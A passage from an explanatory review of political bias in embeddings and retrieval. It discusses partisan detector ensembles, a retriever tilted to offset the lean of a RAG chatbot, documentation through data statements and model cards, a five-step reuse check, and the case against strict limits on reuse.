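Feng and colleagues combined detectors built on left-wing and right-wing text instead of removing slant. They expected the errors of models with different leanings to offset each other. The table compares the balanced accuracy of this ensemble with that of single models.

| Model | Hate speech, first dataset | Hate speech, second dataset | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
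| Original RoBERTa | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Average partisan model | 88.58 | 89.83 | 87.24 |
| Best partisan model | 88.78 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Partisan ensemble | 90.21 | 91.84 | 90.88 |

On misinformation, the ensemble scored 2.27 points above the best partisan model and 2.08 above the original RoBERTa. Those are useful gains, but an ensemble of almost any models tends to beat its members. Suppose three models are each right 87 per cent of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right

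0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 0.954

or about 95 per cent of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still right only 87 per cent of the time. Real ensembles fall in between, and training the same model from different random starts is often enough to make some of the errors differ.

The proper control would be an ensemble of four models that share a leaning, or of four ordinary RoBERTa detectors, but Feng and colleagues compared their ensemble only with single models. If the control also gained 2 points, political variety would have added nothing. They also don't break down the ensemble's errors by target group or news outlet, so their results show that it was more accurate but not whether it was fairer.

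An ensemble also costs more to run, and the researchers note that people may have to settle disagreements between the models. If two left-wing and two right-wing models had equal votes, a split along political lines would be a tie, so the most political cases would go to a human.

Feng and colleagues also suggest choosing the training text to suit the task. To detect hate speech from white supremacists, for example, a developer might continue pretraining a model on text from communities that oppose them. This suggestion depends on the finding that models are more sensitive to offences by the opposing political side, which their own misinformation results support only weakly.

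### Offsetting a chatbot's lean through its retriever

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim and colleagues made a retriever lean the opposite way from the rest of the system. The retriever, GTE-base, supplied one document to a language model, which chose between a liberal and a conservative answer. For 600 training questions, they collected documents that a judging model had labelled liberal or conservative. They then trained the retriever to place each question nearer the conservative documents and further from the liberal ones.

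The researchers made 60 versions of the retriever for the political task by varying the amount of training. They connected 20 of these, spread across the range from liberal to conservative, to each of six language models. The lean of the answers rose roughly linearly with the lean of the retriever, and the slope was steeper for language models that followed the retrieved text more closely. The researchers could then find the retriever lean that made each language model's answers average zero.

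The table gives the results for five of the models. Lean runs from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative), and the original retriever's lean was −0.43. Search quality is measured on other search tasks with NDCG@1, a score for how relevant the first result is. The original retriever scored 0.526.

| Language model | Answer lean without retrieval | Answer lean with original retriever | Retriever lean needed for zero | Search quality of that retriever |
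|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.481 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.503 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 0.513 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.526 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.486 |

The method worked for these models, and a retriever with 109 million parameters could balance the answers of a language model with 405 billion. But each model needed a different correction, which its own lean did not predict. Llama 405B and Mistral had the same lean without retrieval, yet Llama 405B needed an almost balanced retriever and Mistral a strongly conservative one. Retrieved text had a stronger effect on Llama 405B. Moving the retriever by 0.47 moved its answers by 0.47, while moving the retriever by 0.96 moved Mistral's answers by only 0.52. For an additional model, Qwen 2 7B, the effect was so weak that no retriever could bring the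 lean of its answers to zero.

Search quality fell by about 9 per cent for Llama 8B's retriever and did not fall for Gemma 27B's. Kim and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, which stretches each query along the direction of the word "republican". It could also balance the answers, but it lowered search quality to 0.422 for Llama 8B and 0.369 for Mistral. Choosing at random among the top results had no visible effect, because most of the top eight documents already leaned liberal.

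A developer would have to choose a retriever by testing candidates with the chosen language model on realistic questions, and test again after changing the model. Small changes in the mix of documents mattered less. On a collection of 2,564 documents, half liberal and half conservative, the best retriever stayed close to balance when the proportions shifted slightly.

The measurement is also rough. GPT-4o-mini, the model the researchers used to judge a document's political leaning, agreed with human raters 60 per cent of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 64 per cent of the time. An average of zero can hide large differences between subjects, such as conservative answers on every question about guns and liberal ones on every question about taxes.

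The offset helps only inside the system it was made for. A retriever lean of 0.53 means that conservative results rank first 53 percentage points more often than liberal ones. Readers would see a strongly tilted selection if a company used Mistral's retriever for an ordinary search page, or if they opened the chatbot's sources.

Shifting every search in one direction also wouldn't remove the echo Tang and colleagues found, since results for left-leaning and right-leaning queries could move by the same amount. Tang and colleagues tried rewriting queries by translating health questions from African American Language into mainstream English, but retrievers still ranked the right answer lower than for questions originally written in mainstream English. They expect a remedy will have to change the vectors, which they leave to later work.

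### Data statements and model cards

None of these remedies guarantees that an embedding is safe for every political task, so users need to know what went into it. A data statement describes a system's training text, including how the developers chose it, who wrote it, and in what language and setting. A model card is a short document published with a trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, and test results, preferably for different groups and conditions as well as overall.

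A data statement for an embedding trained on news should list the outlets, because "news articles" is too vague to be useful. It should give each outlet's share of the words, since shares of articles can be misleading. It should also give the countries, languages and dates, and explain how the makers treated duplicate agency reports. The model card should report tests with politicians' names and state whether the makers advise against uses such as scoring coverage of candidates.

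Recent embeddings are trained in two stages, first as a language model and then on pairs of related texts, and this information is needed for both. Fan and colleagues point out that each batch of pairs often comes from a single source, which can leave different sources in separate regions of the vector space. A list of outlets for the second stage alone would omit the original model's training text and wouldn't show the effect of the batches. Outsiders studying a closed model, such as the OpenAI model that Tang and colleagues tested, depend on the company's disclosures and their own tests.

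Developers can also state limits on how their embeddings should be used. Spliethöver and colleagues trained embeddings on partisan news to measure the stereotypes in it, and warn that the resulting models are "not very applicable to other tasks" given the nature of the articles and the small amount of text. The warning is useful because their averaged BERT vectors did well on general word similarity, which could make them seem suitable for unrelated work.

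Disclosure also has limits. Developers may never read the list of news outlets used for training, and they can't tell from it how much the slant will alter a program's output. Documentation is most useful for deciding which tests to run.

### A check before reuse

The studies of political bias suggest five steps for anyone who plans to use a published embedding on political text.

1. List the outlets and dates in the training text and compare them with the text that the embedding will process. Embeddings from different outlets carry different associations, and an outlet's slant can change within a few years. If the makers don't disclose the sources, the remaining steps matter more.

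2. Swap names and parties while keeping the rest of each sentence the same. Use politicians from the country where the program will run, and match them by gender and seniority, so that neither gets mixed up with party, as gender did in the Polish audit.

3. Build the program again with a second embedding and the same labelled examples, as Yang and Roberts did with the two Chinese encyclopedias. The second embedding should come from clearly different sources. Agreement is only weak reassurance, since all seven published sets that Rozado examined leaned the same way.

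4. Compare errors by topic and by source, and count errors in each direction separately. Overall accuracy hid the political differences in the Chinese experiment.

5. Test the program on local text that people have labelled, using outlets that supplied none of its training examples.

The fourth step is informative only if the programs disagree on enough headlines. Suppose two programs score the same 200 headlines about one party and disagree on 20. If one program gives the more favourable label in 15 of those cases, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If it does so in 13 cases, the figure is about 26 per cent. A developer who finds only a few disagreements should label more headlines before concluding that the programs treat the party alike.

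In *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations*, Kamal, Hartford and colleagues (2023) illustrate the value of the fifth step. They trained classifiers to label articles as left, centre or right, using 37,554 articles from 389 outlets. A BERT classifier was right 74.9 per cent of the time when its training and test articles came from the same outlets, but only 51.6 per cent of the time on new outlets. Adding each outlet's Wikipedia description raised accuracy on new outlets to 68.5 per cent.

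Although fewer labels were wrong, the average error rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.60. By the same calculation as for Baly and colleagues' classifier, the share of articles placed on the opposite side rose from about 11 to 29 per cent. Anyone choosing between the two versions on accuracy alone would have picked the one that made this worse error more often. Sixty-five of the outlets also had no Wikipedia page, and small local newspapers are especially likely to lack one.

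Passing all five steps shows only that, on the text tested, the choice of embedding had little effect on how the program treated each side, not that the embedding is neutral. A developer who finds a large effect can still use the embedding where the effect does little harm, such as finding duplicate articles, and avoid using it to score candidates or rank election news.

### The case against strict limits

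A stricter rule would allow an embedding to be used only on text from the outlets, country and period it was trained on. This would prevent some of the accuracy loss that occurs on unfamiliar outlets, but it wouldn't remove slant, because an embedding used only on the newspaper it was trained on still carries that newspaper's associations. For example, a sentiment program built on the *People's Daily* would still be unfair to protesters if it scored only *People's Daily* headlines.

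The rule would also prevent much useful work on small collections. A local newspaper with 2,000 articles of 500 words each has a million words, which was far too few for good word2vec vectors in Sahlgren and Lenci's tests. Pretrained models avoid this problem because they have already learned most of their English from other text. On the same similarity test, Spliethöver and colleagues' averaged BERT vectors reached a correlation of 0.74 for the neutral articles and 0.77 for the liberal set, which was more than three times as large. Few researchers with a small collection would get better results by training a model from scratch.

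Without an embedding trained elsewhere, a small newsroom or a researcher studying a minority language may have to count keywords instead. A keyword list can also be slanted, and it misses synonyms. Limiting the tasks these users apply the embedding to, and testing it on a few hundred local examples, serves them better than banning embeddings trained elsewhere.

Slanted embeddings are also useful for studying slant. Hofmann and colleagues treat ideological bias as a neutral property of the vectors that can reveal how political groups reason. In their Reddit data, the political dimensions captured broad judgements of good and bad and reflected changes in the left-right spectrum during Donald Trump's presidency. Erasing those dimensions would have removed this evidence. Similarly, the separate outlet models that Rozado and al-Gharbi trained are useful only because each one keeps its outlet's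 associations.
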